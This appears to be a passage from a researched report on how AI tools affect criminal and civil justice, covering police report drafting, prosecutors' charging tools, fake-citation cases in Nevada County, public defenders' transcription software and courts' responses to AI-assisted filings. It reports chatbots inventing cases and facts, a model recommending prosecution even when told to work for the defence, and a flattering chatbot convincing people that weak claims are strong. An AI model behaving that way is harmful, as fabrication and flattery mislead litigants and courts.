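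Other police departments have had different results with the program. KQED reports that in Fort Collins, Colorado, reports took an average of eight minutes with Draft One and 23 without, but officers may have used it mainly for simple incidents. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped it after three months because checking the drafts took up much of the time it saved, according to EFF, a digital rights group. The Manchester trial covered only one small city, and a current version could do better than the 2024 model it used.

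The reports may also be slightly less accurate. In a later study summarised by the ACLU, a civil liberties group, 92 senior officers judged 80 reports without knowing that Draft One had helped to write 20 of them. The officers couldn't tell which ones these were and rated them no better overall, but rated them lower on accuracy, by enough to move an average report from the 50th to the 36th percentile. This is weak evidence, since the officers scored five qualities and a single difference of that size could be chance. They also hadn't been at the scene, so they could judge only how accurate a report seemed.

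A defendant who goes to trial can use a police officer's mistakes against the officer. But EFF found that Draft One, the software that helps write police reports, deleted its first draft when the officer closed the window, so the defence lawyer may be unable to find out which words the software wrote. A defendant who pleads guilty never questions the officer.

Even if the software saved police a lot of time, prosecutors wouldn't necessarily benefit. Officers who spend less time writing can make more arrests, and the same number of prosecutors would then have more cases. In the model above, that weakens the threat of a trial.

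### Searching evidence and choosing charges

Prosecutors' own tools matter more for plea bargaining, because they save time, and a shortage of time limits the number of trials. Prosecutors use AI to find important moments in recordings, such as when an officer tells a suspect that he may stay silent. The Blavatnik School of Government's *United States of America* lists NICE Justice as a product that prosecutors use to review evidence.

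These searches can help the accused too. A prosecutor's office that can search every recording has less of an excuse for failing to disclose evidence that favours the defendant. It may also discover an illegal police search before the defence does and drop the case. *Parity in Practice* (Clark, 2026), a paper for the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, mentions that some prosecutors already use AI to look for wrongful convictions and for prisoners who qualify for a shorter sentence.

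Other companies sell tools that help prosecutors decide whether to bring charges. ProsecutionAI produces a first draft of the charges and a memo on the case. The company claims this cuts a day's work to an hour, which would save a lot of time in an office with a backlog.

A tool that drafts charges could also influence which cases go ahead. Pulvino and colleagues took 20 real police reports about shoplifting and drug offences and wrote a second version of each with an obvious legal flaw, such as unconstitutional conduct by the police. They then had GPT-3.5 write more than 140,000 memos recommending what to do. The model kept recommending prosecution for everyone, even when the evidence was weak, when the police had broken the law, or when they instructed it to work for the defence. The researchers had expected to find racial bias instead.

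GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and a current model may well notice an illegal search that it ignored. The researchers think newer models will have their own biases, but they didn't test any of those models. Their experiment is a good reason to test these products before using them, but it is weak evidence of how they behave now. A bias towards prosecution would matter most in busy offices, where a tired prosecutor may accept the first draft.

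### The Nevada County cases

In the summer of 2025, prosecutors in Nevada County, California, cited invented or misdescribed legal authorities in four criminal cases. In one, Kyle Kjoller was asking the courts to release him from jail. The prosecutors' reply cited eight decisions, three of which didn't exist, according to Jenner & Block's *California Courts Send Clear Message*.

Of the defendants in the other three cases, one asked the court to exclude evidence from his trial on drug charges and two asked for mental health treatment instead of prosecution, according to Government Technology's *Northern California Courts Grappling With AI-Generated Errors*. In all four cases, the prosecutor had to write a reply to the defendant's request. A busy office is most tempted to use AI to draft such replies, and a mistake in one can keep somebody in jail.

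Kjoller's lawyers asked a state appeals court to investigate, and it refused. In January 2026 the California Supreme Court told the appeals court to make the prosecutors explain why they shouldn't be punished. The next month the prosecutors' office admitted that its reply had "all the markings" of AI errors, according to *Holding Prosecutors Accountable for Using Erroneous Legal Citations* by Civil Rights Corps, the non-profit that represents Kjoller. The office has since trained its staff, told them to check every citation, and taken one prosecutor off casework.

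Johnson (2026) reports in *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases* that Madison Maxwell, a former prosecutor who oversaw three of the cases, swore in a statement that her supervisor had urged staff to use AI without giving them any training or rules. She also said the supervisor stopped her from reporting the mistakes immediately. Maxwell was trying to avoid a penalty herself, so she had a reason to blame her former office. In August 2026 the appeals court decided to appoint a judge to establish the facts.

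Kjoller was convicted on several felony firearms charges, but the false citations concerned his release before trial, not his guilt. Johnson describes the four cases as some of the only known examples of American prosecutors making such errors with AI. Others may have gone unnoticed. A national non-profit checked the prosecutors' citations for Kjoller, but a lawyer with 1,000 clients can't check citations that way. California's public defenders similarly told the court that prosecutors' mistakes are less likely to come to light (The Almanac).

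Defence lawyers make the same mistakes. A federal judge in Sacramento fined a public defender $1,500 for citing a case that didn't exist. In New Mexico, a lawyer appealing against a murder conviction filed a brief with police testimony and witnesses that ChatGPT had made up, according to KSL's *Lawyer cites fake witnesses in murder case and blames ChatGPT*. Either side's mistakes can hurt the accused, who may stay in jail because nobody noticed a prosecutor's invented case, or lose an argument that could have freed him because his own lawyer was caught citing one.

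### What defenders can now read

The defence usually needs help with recordings more than with writing. Cheong and colleagues interviewed 16 current or former public defenders and one investigator. Many said research and writing took fairly little of their time, since their offices share old motions they can adapt. But 16 of the 17 were eager to use AI on the evidence. One described cases in which prosecutors hand over 12 hours of video, perhaps ten of them unrelated to the crime. Another had a case with more than 100,000 records, many of them duplicates.

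The program JusticeText transcribes body-camera video, interviews and jail phone calls, so a lawyer can search for a word and go straight to the moment it was said. Kentucky's state defender agency has used it since 2023, and an investigator at the New Orleans defenders' office says on the company's website that one case with more than 20 interviews would have taken her three times as long without it (JusticeText).

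On a page promoting the program, Thomson Reuters describes a Nevada investigator who reviewed 21 videos, totalling nearly 19 hours, in two hours, which the company counts as a saving of 17 hours. It also mentions a case in which footage helped reduce a murder charge to manslaughter.

The seller chose these examples, and they don't show what would have happened without the software. It saved 17 hours only if somebody would otherwise have watched every video at normal speed. A lawyer with two hours per client would have read the police report, watched a few minutes of video and missed the rest. Her clients benefit because she knows the evidence better, not because she works fewer hours. A rich defendant could always pay somebody to watch all the video, and cheap transcripts bring poorer defendants closer to that.

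Searching a transcript for "consent" finds the moment when an officer asks to look in a car, but misses a silent police search off to one side. The defenders told Cheong and colleagues that they would still check the original recording.

AI has been less useful to public defenders for answering legal questions. In a test described in *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (Stammbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), experienced lawyers at New Jersey's public defender office put 100 questions to NotebookLM, a Google program that answers from documents the user supplies. They found problems in 66 per cent of the answers, such as invented citations and missed legal distinctions.

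The researchers and the office then built a search tool that uses AI to find and summarise passages in 2,896 of the office's own appeal briefs from the past 25 years, but not to write new arguments or citations. Lawyers tried it with 194 searches and rated as relevant about two-thirds of the passages they judged. The researchers didn't measure whether the tool saves time or wins cases. A person charged with a crime may be in court only once, but his public defender's office is there every day, and the tool gives its new lawyers some of the experience that Galanter thought made repeat players strong.

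### Who gets the tools, and who gets the data?

Police and prosecutors collect most of the evidence, so they can search it before the defence sees any of it. They can also limit what the defence does with it. Two people told Cheong and colleagues that prosecutors hand over sensitive material, such as bank records, only if defenders promise not to put it into an AI system. The promise can protect an informant's identity, but it also rules out automatic transcripts. A program that runs on the defenders' own computers might solve this, if the prosecutor agrees.

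The state pays for both sides' software, though not equally. Clark reports that some prosecutors' offices are testing AI products made for large organisations, while many public defenders and solo lawyers can't afford them. One defender told Cheong and colleagues that her county must approve every purchase, which is slow. Private lawyers who take court-appointed cases often must pay for their own tools, and one couldn't afford a subscription to a standard legal database. Ten of the 17 people interviewed had never used AI for work.

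Rules on disclosing AI use apply mostly to lawyers' court filings. Clark counts nearly two dozen jurisdictions where lawyers must disclose that they used AI, check what it wrote, or both. These rules cover a defender's motion as well as a prosecutor's reply, but not necessarily the police report behind the charge or a program that helped a prosecutor decide whom to charge.

No study seems to have shown yet that AI changes charges, guilty pleas, dismissals or sentences. The best experiment on the accusers' side measured only how long police reports took to write. On the defence side, there are plausible accounts of hours saved but no controlled comparison. A researcher could make one by following counties whose defenders received transcription software at different times.

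For now, prosecutors look more likely than defendants to gain overall, because they get the evidence and the tools earlier and can spend any hours they save on whichever cases they choose. The largest individual gains, though, probably go to defendants whose best evidence is in a recording that nobody would otherwise have watched.

### Prisoners who file alone

The state must provide a lawyer for a first appeal, but generally not for anything after that. Many prisoners therefore write their own petitions for habeas corpus, which ask a judge to decide whether the state is holding them lawfully. The prisoner starts this case, but he is still answering the state's original accusation.

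Petitions seem well suited to AI. The federal filing fee is only $5, so nearly all of the burden of filing is reading the trial record and writing the argument. But most prisoners can't freely use the internet. A relative can give the transcript to a chatbot and post the draft to the prison, but not every prisoner has a helpful relative and a copy of the transcript. People on parole can file the same petition with a chatbot on their phone. Zhang and colleagues found that the self-represented share of other federal cases has risen compared with prisoners' petitions, which suggests that AI has so far helped people outside prison more than prisoners.

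A prisoner also risks more with a bad draft than most people who sue without a lawyer. He usually has one year to file a federal petition, and he needs permission to file a second. If a chatbot leaves out his best argument or invents a case, he may not get another chance. He can't pressure the state by running up its legal costs either, because a judge reads the petition first and the state doesn't have to reply unless the judge orders it to.

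## How do courts and lawmakers change the balance?

American prisoners filed many more lawsuits in the early 1990s, and Congress responded with the Prison Litigation Reform Act, which requires prisoners to take a complaint through every stage of the prison's own procedure before going to court. Senator Orrin Hatch said the Act would relieve a system "overburdened by frivolous prisoner lawsuits". But a prisoner with a good claim can also lose it by missing a step or a deadline in that procedure.

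When courts have more cases than they can handle, judges and legislators tighten procedure or narrow rights. Arbel calls such rules "legal thermostats" because they respond to caseloads as a thermostat responds to temperature. If AI helps twice as many people to sue and stricter rules then keep out half of them, the same number of people get a hearing as before.

The pressure comes from judges' limited time. According to The Denver Focal's *Colorado Federal Court Braces for 7,000 Civil Filings* (2026), Colorado's federal court used to receive about 3,500 civil cases a year. Scott Varholak, its chief magistrate judge, expects 7,000 in 2026. He blames petitions from detained immigrants and AI-assisted suits. About 100 of these petitions arrive each week, enough to add 3,500 cases in 35 weeks, so AI may explain only a small part of the doubling. But magistrate judges, who rank below the court's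 other judges, handle most motions from people without lawyers, and Varholak says AI has made those filings longer.

Abramowicz points out that many legal rules already depend on what litigation costs. For example, judges refuse discovery that is too expensive for the case, and they consider the cost of a hearing when deciding what procedure the state must follow before it takes someone's liberty or property. He calls these rules "automatic stabilizers" because, as legal work gets cheaper, judges can relax them without waiting for a new law. He also wants judges to say when cost is their reason for a strict rule, so that later judges know when to loosen it.

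These two accounts predict opposite changes, because cheaper work for the parties is a reason to loosen the rules and more work for judges is a reason to tighten them. AI has so far cut costs much more for the parties than for the courts, so tightening seems more likely.

### Australia's workplace tribunal

Australia's Fair Work Commission, the national tribunal for workplace disputes, received 44,075 cases in the year to June 2025 and almost as many in the next ten months, according to The Next Web's *Australia's workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload* (2026). Its president, Adam Hatcher, says the workload has risen by more than 70 per cent in three years, mainly because of AI. The Fair Work Commission's *General Manager statement* (2026) also mentions tight budgets and more people representing themselves.

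Hatcher publicly asked for new laws in February 2026 (HSF Kramer, 2026). The government introduced a bill in June, and it took effect on 6 July. In *Reforms to bolster the Fair Work Commission*, workplace minister Rishworth (2026) presented it as a response to AI and to "paid agents", who represent workers for a fee.

### Filing fees

The filing fee matters much more when drafting is cheap. A $400 fee is about 12 per cent of what the housekeeper would pay to start her case with a lawyer, but 98 per cent if AI drafts the complaint for $10.

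The table compares a $400 fee with a $50 fee. It assumes that accusers represent themselves, pay $10 for AI, don't count the value of their own time, and sue whenever they expect to gain on average.

| Claim | Chance of winning | Average value | With a $400 fee | With a $50 fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $450 in unpaid overtime | 80% | $360 | No suit | Suit |
| $1,000 rent deposit | 80% | $800 | Suit | Suit |
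| $2,000 consumer complaint | 5% | $100 | No suit | Suit |
| $50,000 discrimination claim | 2% | $1,000 | Suit | Suit |

A flat fee deters claims that are worth little on average, whether because the case is weak or because the sum is small. The $400 fee keeps out the weak consumer complaint, but also the overtime claim that the worker would win four times out of five. It doesn't stop the discrimination claim, even though that claim would lose 49 times out of 50.

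American courts usually let a winner recover the fee from the loser, which makes the fee a better filter. With a $400 fee, the overtime claim then brings in $680 on average and is worth filing, while the consumer complaint brings in $120 and still isn't. But the worker must first have $410 they can afford to lose. A tenant with $300 in the bank can't sue for her deposit, however strong her case, while someone with savings can gamble on the discrimination claim. Courts can waive the fee for the poorest people, so the fee probably does most harm to those who earn slightly too much for a waiver.

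High filing fees can protect poor people when they are the accused. For example, a debt buyer might spend $25 on paperwork for each suit, not counting the cost of delivering the papers, and collect 30 per cent of the balance. It would break even on a debt of $250 if the filing fee were $50, and on a debt of about $1,420 if the fee were $400. The $400 fee that stops the overtime worker from suing would also protect someone who owes $1,000 from being sued.

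On 1 December 2026 the fee for a US federal appeal rose from $600 to $665. It had been $500 three years earlier, according to Fix the Court's *Judiciary Voted in March to Increase Filing Fees* (2026), which estimates that 15,000 to 20,000 appellants a year will pay the new fee. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court, District of Oregon's *Fee Increases Effective December 1, 2026* (2026) describes that day's increases as adjustments for inflation, so they weren't aimed at AI. In Australia, the Fair Work Commission's *Increase to the application fee for 2026–27* (2026) lists the fee for a dismissal claim as A$92.70, which is much closer to the $50 column.

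### Stricter complaints, early screening and page limits

In *Twombly* (2007) and *Iqbal* (2009), the US Supreme Court began to require that the facts in a complaint make the claim plausible. Before that, a complaint survived if any conceivable set of facts could support it. The court wanted to spare the accused the expense of discovery in hopeless cases. But research that Arbel cites found the change had little effect on filings except among people without lawyers, who also had more of their cases dismissed. The stricter rule is especially hard on a worker whose employer holds the evidence she would need to describe.

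AI weakens this filter because a chatbot can turn a vague grievance into a detailed complaint, sometimes by inventing the details. Judges may then ask for more detail, as some in New York already have in suits over inaccessible websites.

A judge can also ask for evidence at the start of a case. In some lawsuits over toxic chemicals, American judges issue "Lone Pine" orders, which require each claimant to provide preliminary evidence of an injury and its cause. AI can't replace a doctor's statement, so these orders should still work against invented claims. They help companies that face thousands of claims, but they also end the claims of injured people who can't pay for an expert so early.

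Screening claims before the accused have to respond can save them more than a motion to dismiss. Hall & Wilcox's *Fair Work Commission responds to surge in AI-generated claims* (2026) describes a research report for the Australian tribunal that suggests checking eligibility more carefully before claims go ahead. This would help employers, and it could also save workers from paying for a claim they can't bring. But the tribunal might reject someone's good claim because they described it badly.

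Page limits target long filings. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork* describes Donald Sauve, a Minnesota man who sued his ex-wife, her lawyer and a state judge. A federal court dismissed his handwritten complaint within a month. He then filed a typed one, written with ChatGPT and Claude, and 50 more documents. Judge Patrick Schiltz dismissed that complaint too, and objected to having to search hundreds of pages for a usable argument.

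Although a strict limit on the length of each document would save some reading, it would mostly burden people who have a complicated case and nobody to help them cut it down. Others can use AI to shorten a text as easily as to lengthen it, and they can still file 50 documents.

### Bans on repeat filers

Schiltz also ordered the court to shred anything further Sauve sent. In November 2026 a Florida appeals court similarly ordered its clerk to reject filings from Willie Joe Jones, a disbarred lawyer with a fraud conviction, unless a Florida lawyer signs them. Jones had filed more than 70 documents since April 2025, many written with AI, according to Hill (2026), in *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says*.

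Bans like these protect the other side from having to reply endlessly, but requiring a lawyer's signature can shut out a person with no money, even if he later has a good argument. VGSO's *Key changes to Fair Work Act and Fair Work Commission procedures* (2026) explains that under Australia's new law, once the tribunal has dismissed a single baseless claim, it can require the person to get permission before filing again. This is gentler because he can still ask to file, but stricter because one baseless claim is enough to trigger it.

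Even a lawyer for the accused can see a risk that bans will be overused. Davis Wright Tremaine's *AI-Generated Claims Become Litigation Pressure* (2026) advises businesses to seek a ban only if they can document a pattern of abuse, and not just because someone has no lawyer. Bans also don't help when many people each sue once, and newcomers filed most of the AI-flagged complaints in Cohen-Sasson's sample.

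### Penalties for fake citations

Judges tend to be lenient with people who have no lawyer. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) found that New York state judges dealt with fake citations or other false information in at least 13 cases in a year. Six involved people representing themselves, and the judges didn't impose big fines on non-lawyers. In Colorado, Judge Varholak has never penalised a litigant for fake citations. He finds it hard to punish people for doing their best without a lawyer's research tools.

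Issuing only a warning protects people who trusted a chatbot and may still have a good case. But somebody has to check their citations. Bloomberg Law's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* reports that several courts say this adds to the work of judges and defence lawyers. If there is no penalty, the accused usually pays for that checking. A reasonable compromise would be a warning the first time and a modest penalty the second, since by then the person knows that chatbots invent cases.

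### Telling the court about AI

Since 20 October 2026, anyone who uses generative AI to prepare a document for the Australian tribunal has had to say so and explain how they used it. They must also check that every fact and citation is correct, without using a second AI tool to do it. A witness statement must be based on the witness's own knowledge and written in their own words. If someone breaks these rules, the tribunal can ignore the document, order the person to pay costs or dismiss the case.

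Arbel calls disclosure rules hopeless because nobody can reliably detect AI text, and he expects AI to become so common that a judge will learn no more from an admission of using it than from an admission of using a computer. He is probably right, and the Australian tribunal says that disclosing AI use won't affect how it judges a document. The duty to check is more useful, because a worker who has to confirm each fact should catch details the AI made up. iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings* reports that when Hatcher tried ChatGPT, it wrote a dismissal claim and a witness statement in under ten minutes but invented parts of the story.

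Checking legal sources is harder for a worker than for the employer's lawyer, although the tribunal requires professionals to include a link to every case they cite. Hall & Wilcox also note that AI has its biggest influence earlier, when a flattering chatbot convinces someone that a weak claim is strong. The rule still leaves room for good uses of AI. McNamara (2026) reports in *What does the FWC's new AI guidance mean?* that a self-represented man won a case at the tribunal with AI's help shortly before the rule was published.

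American federal rulemakers have made less progress. They disagree about how to define AI and how much work to impose on lawyers, and are moving towards shelving the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

### Making the loser pay

Fee shifting, which some anti-SLAPP laws already provide, compensates an accused person who defeats a bad claim, but it works only if the accuser has money or property to lose. A person with no savings may never pay an award like the $66,000 in the dispute over one-letter internet addresses. The risk of such an award might also make a homeowner give up a good claim.

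Davis Wright Tremaine think an order may still deter somebody who can't pay, and can help a business if the same person sues again. The internet case gives some reason for doubt, because the accuser had threatened that more people would sue and, according to Strom, at least two others did.

One-way fee shifting, as in the American wage law, avoids part of this problem because a worker who loses usually doesn't pay for the employer's lawyer.

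### Delay

If nobody changes the rules or adds judges, cases take longer. The Australian tribunal says the surge is already affecting its ability to resolve disputes on time.

Delay helps whoever holds the disputed money or property while a case is pending. An employer keeps the unpaid wages, but a tenant also keeps her home while the landlord waits for an eviction order. Delay does the most harm to people who can't wait, such as a sacked worker or an accused person in jail.

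A rush of cases can also change how courts rule. Arbel cites research by the law professor Bert Huang, who found that appeals judges examined civil appeals less closely when they had more administrative cases. Less scrutiny on appeal favours whoever won in the lower court, even if that court made a mistake.

### Should chatbot makers pay for bad legal advice?

*How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026) reports that American judges have begun to ask whether a chatbot should have the same duty as a lawyer to give good advice, and that more state lawmakers are discussing who should pay when its advice is bad. The answers affect accusers and the accused differently, depending on who can claim compensation.

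If users can sue the AI company, a worker who misses a deadline because of its chatbot could recover what she lost. But she would have to prove that the advice was wrong and that she would otherwise have won, which would be difficult and expensive for a small claim. If the accused can sue the AI company, which has plenty of money, they could recover the cost of answering baseless filings. The insurer in the pending Illinois case against OpenAI is making this second kind of claim.

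Broad liability for AI companies could backfire. Arbel thinks they might respond by preventing their models from producing effective legal documents. Insurers and debt buyers would still have lawyers with professional tools, but many debtors and housekeepers would lose the only help they have. Holding companies liable only for invented facts and cases would do less damage, because they can reduce those errors without refusing to discuss the law.

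### Giving courts more capacity

Lawmakers could also fund more judges, but probably not enough. Arbel calculates that the total Americans spend on civil legal aid each year, about $2.7 billion, would increase the federal courts' budget by only 30 per cent. The federal courts asked Congress for 9.3 per cent more for 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Judiciary Budget Request, FY2026* (2025). Meanwhile, docket entries in the early months of self-represented cases rose by 158 per cent per court, according to The Decoder.

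Simpler procedures can reduce the work in each case. The new Australian law lets the tribunal decide dismissal claims from the documents alone if both sides agree, and lets senior staff certify that a dispute hasn't settled. The tribunal also plans to accept more types of claim online. Abramowicz describes an experimental American court for housing repairs, where inspectors who aren't lawyers examine the home and report to the judge. This reduces a tenant's need to prove a leak with legal papers and a small landlord's need for a lawyer to respond.

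Arbel mainly proposes that courts use AI themselves. Software could attach a summary and the key passages to every filing. A judge could ask the software whether a long brief mentions the deadline for suing, and check the passage it finds. The Los Angeles project on default judgments applies a similar idea to debt cases. AI-assisted filings may also make some of this work easier. Judge Braswell, quoted in *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits*, says she finds cases with such filings easier to rule on.

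According to The Decoder, Shah and Levy suggest loosening the ban on federal judges using AI to draft rulings, sending more simple cases to magistrate judges, and perhaps creating a new lower court in which AI does most of the work. Colorado's magistrate judges are already overwhelmed, so sending them more cases would require more magistrate judges or better tools.

### How much should a judge delegate?

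Legal scholar Richard Re worries that judges who let AI write their opinions will think less carefully, because writing forces a judge to notice when an argument doesn't work. He also expects AI-written opinions to sound alike and the public to respect them less. The scholar Aziz Huq has considered whether people should have a right to a human decision, but according to Abramowicz, he prefers a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, which would make accuracy the standard.

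Arbel replies that judges already rely on clerks to summarise documents and draft opinions, and remain responsible for the result. He also thinks critics should compare AI with what courts would otherwise do. A $400 fee turns people away without anyone considering their case, whereas AI can at least help a judge consider it.

Arbel's argument is convincing for searching, summarising and checking forms, where a person can look at the original. It is weaker for drafting a ruling, because a tired judge may accept a well-written draft without testing its reasoning. Some courts are setting limits. The Supreme Court and the County Court of Victoria, in Australia, issued guidelines for judges in 2026. Australia's workplace tribunal, the Fair Work Commission, requires all staff to take basic AI training and has made one official accountable for its use of AI, according to its *Artificial intelligence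 transparency statement* (2025).

Even a summary of the filings can favour the stronger side. Suppose a self-represented worker writes on page 12 of her filing that her manager admitted in a text message that he owed her the money, and the court's software leaves this out of its summary. A company's lawyer would notice such an omission and object, but the worker may not know that the judge read a summary. Courts could reduce this risk by showing both sides the summary and letting them correct it before the judge relies on it.
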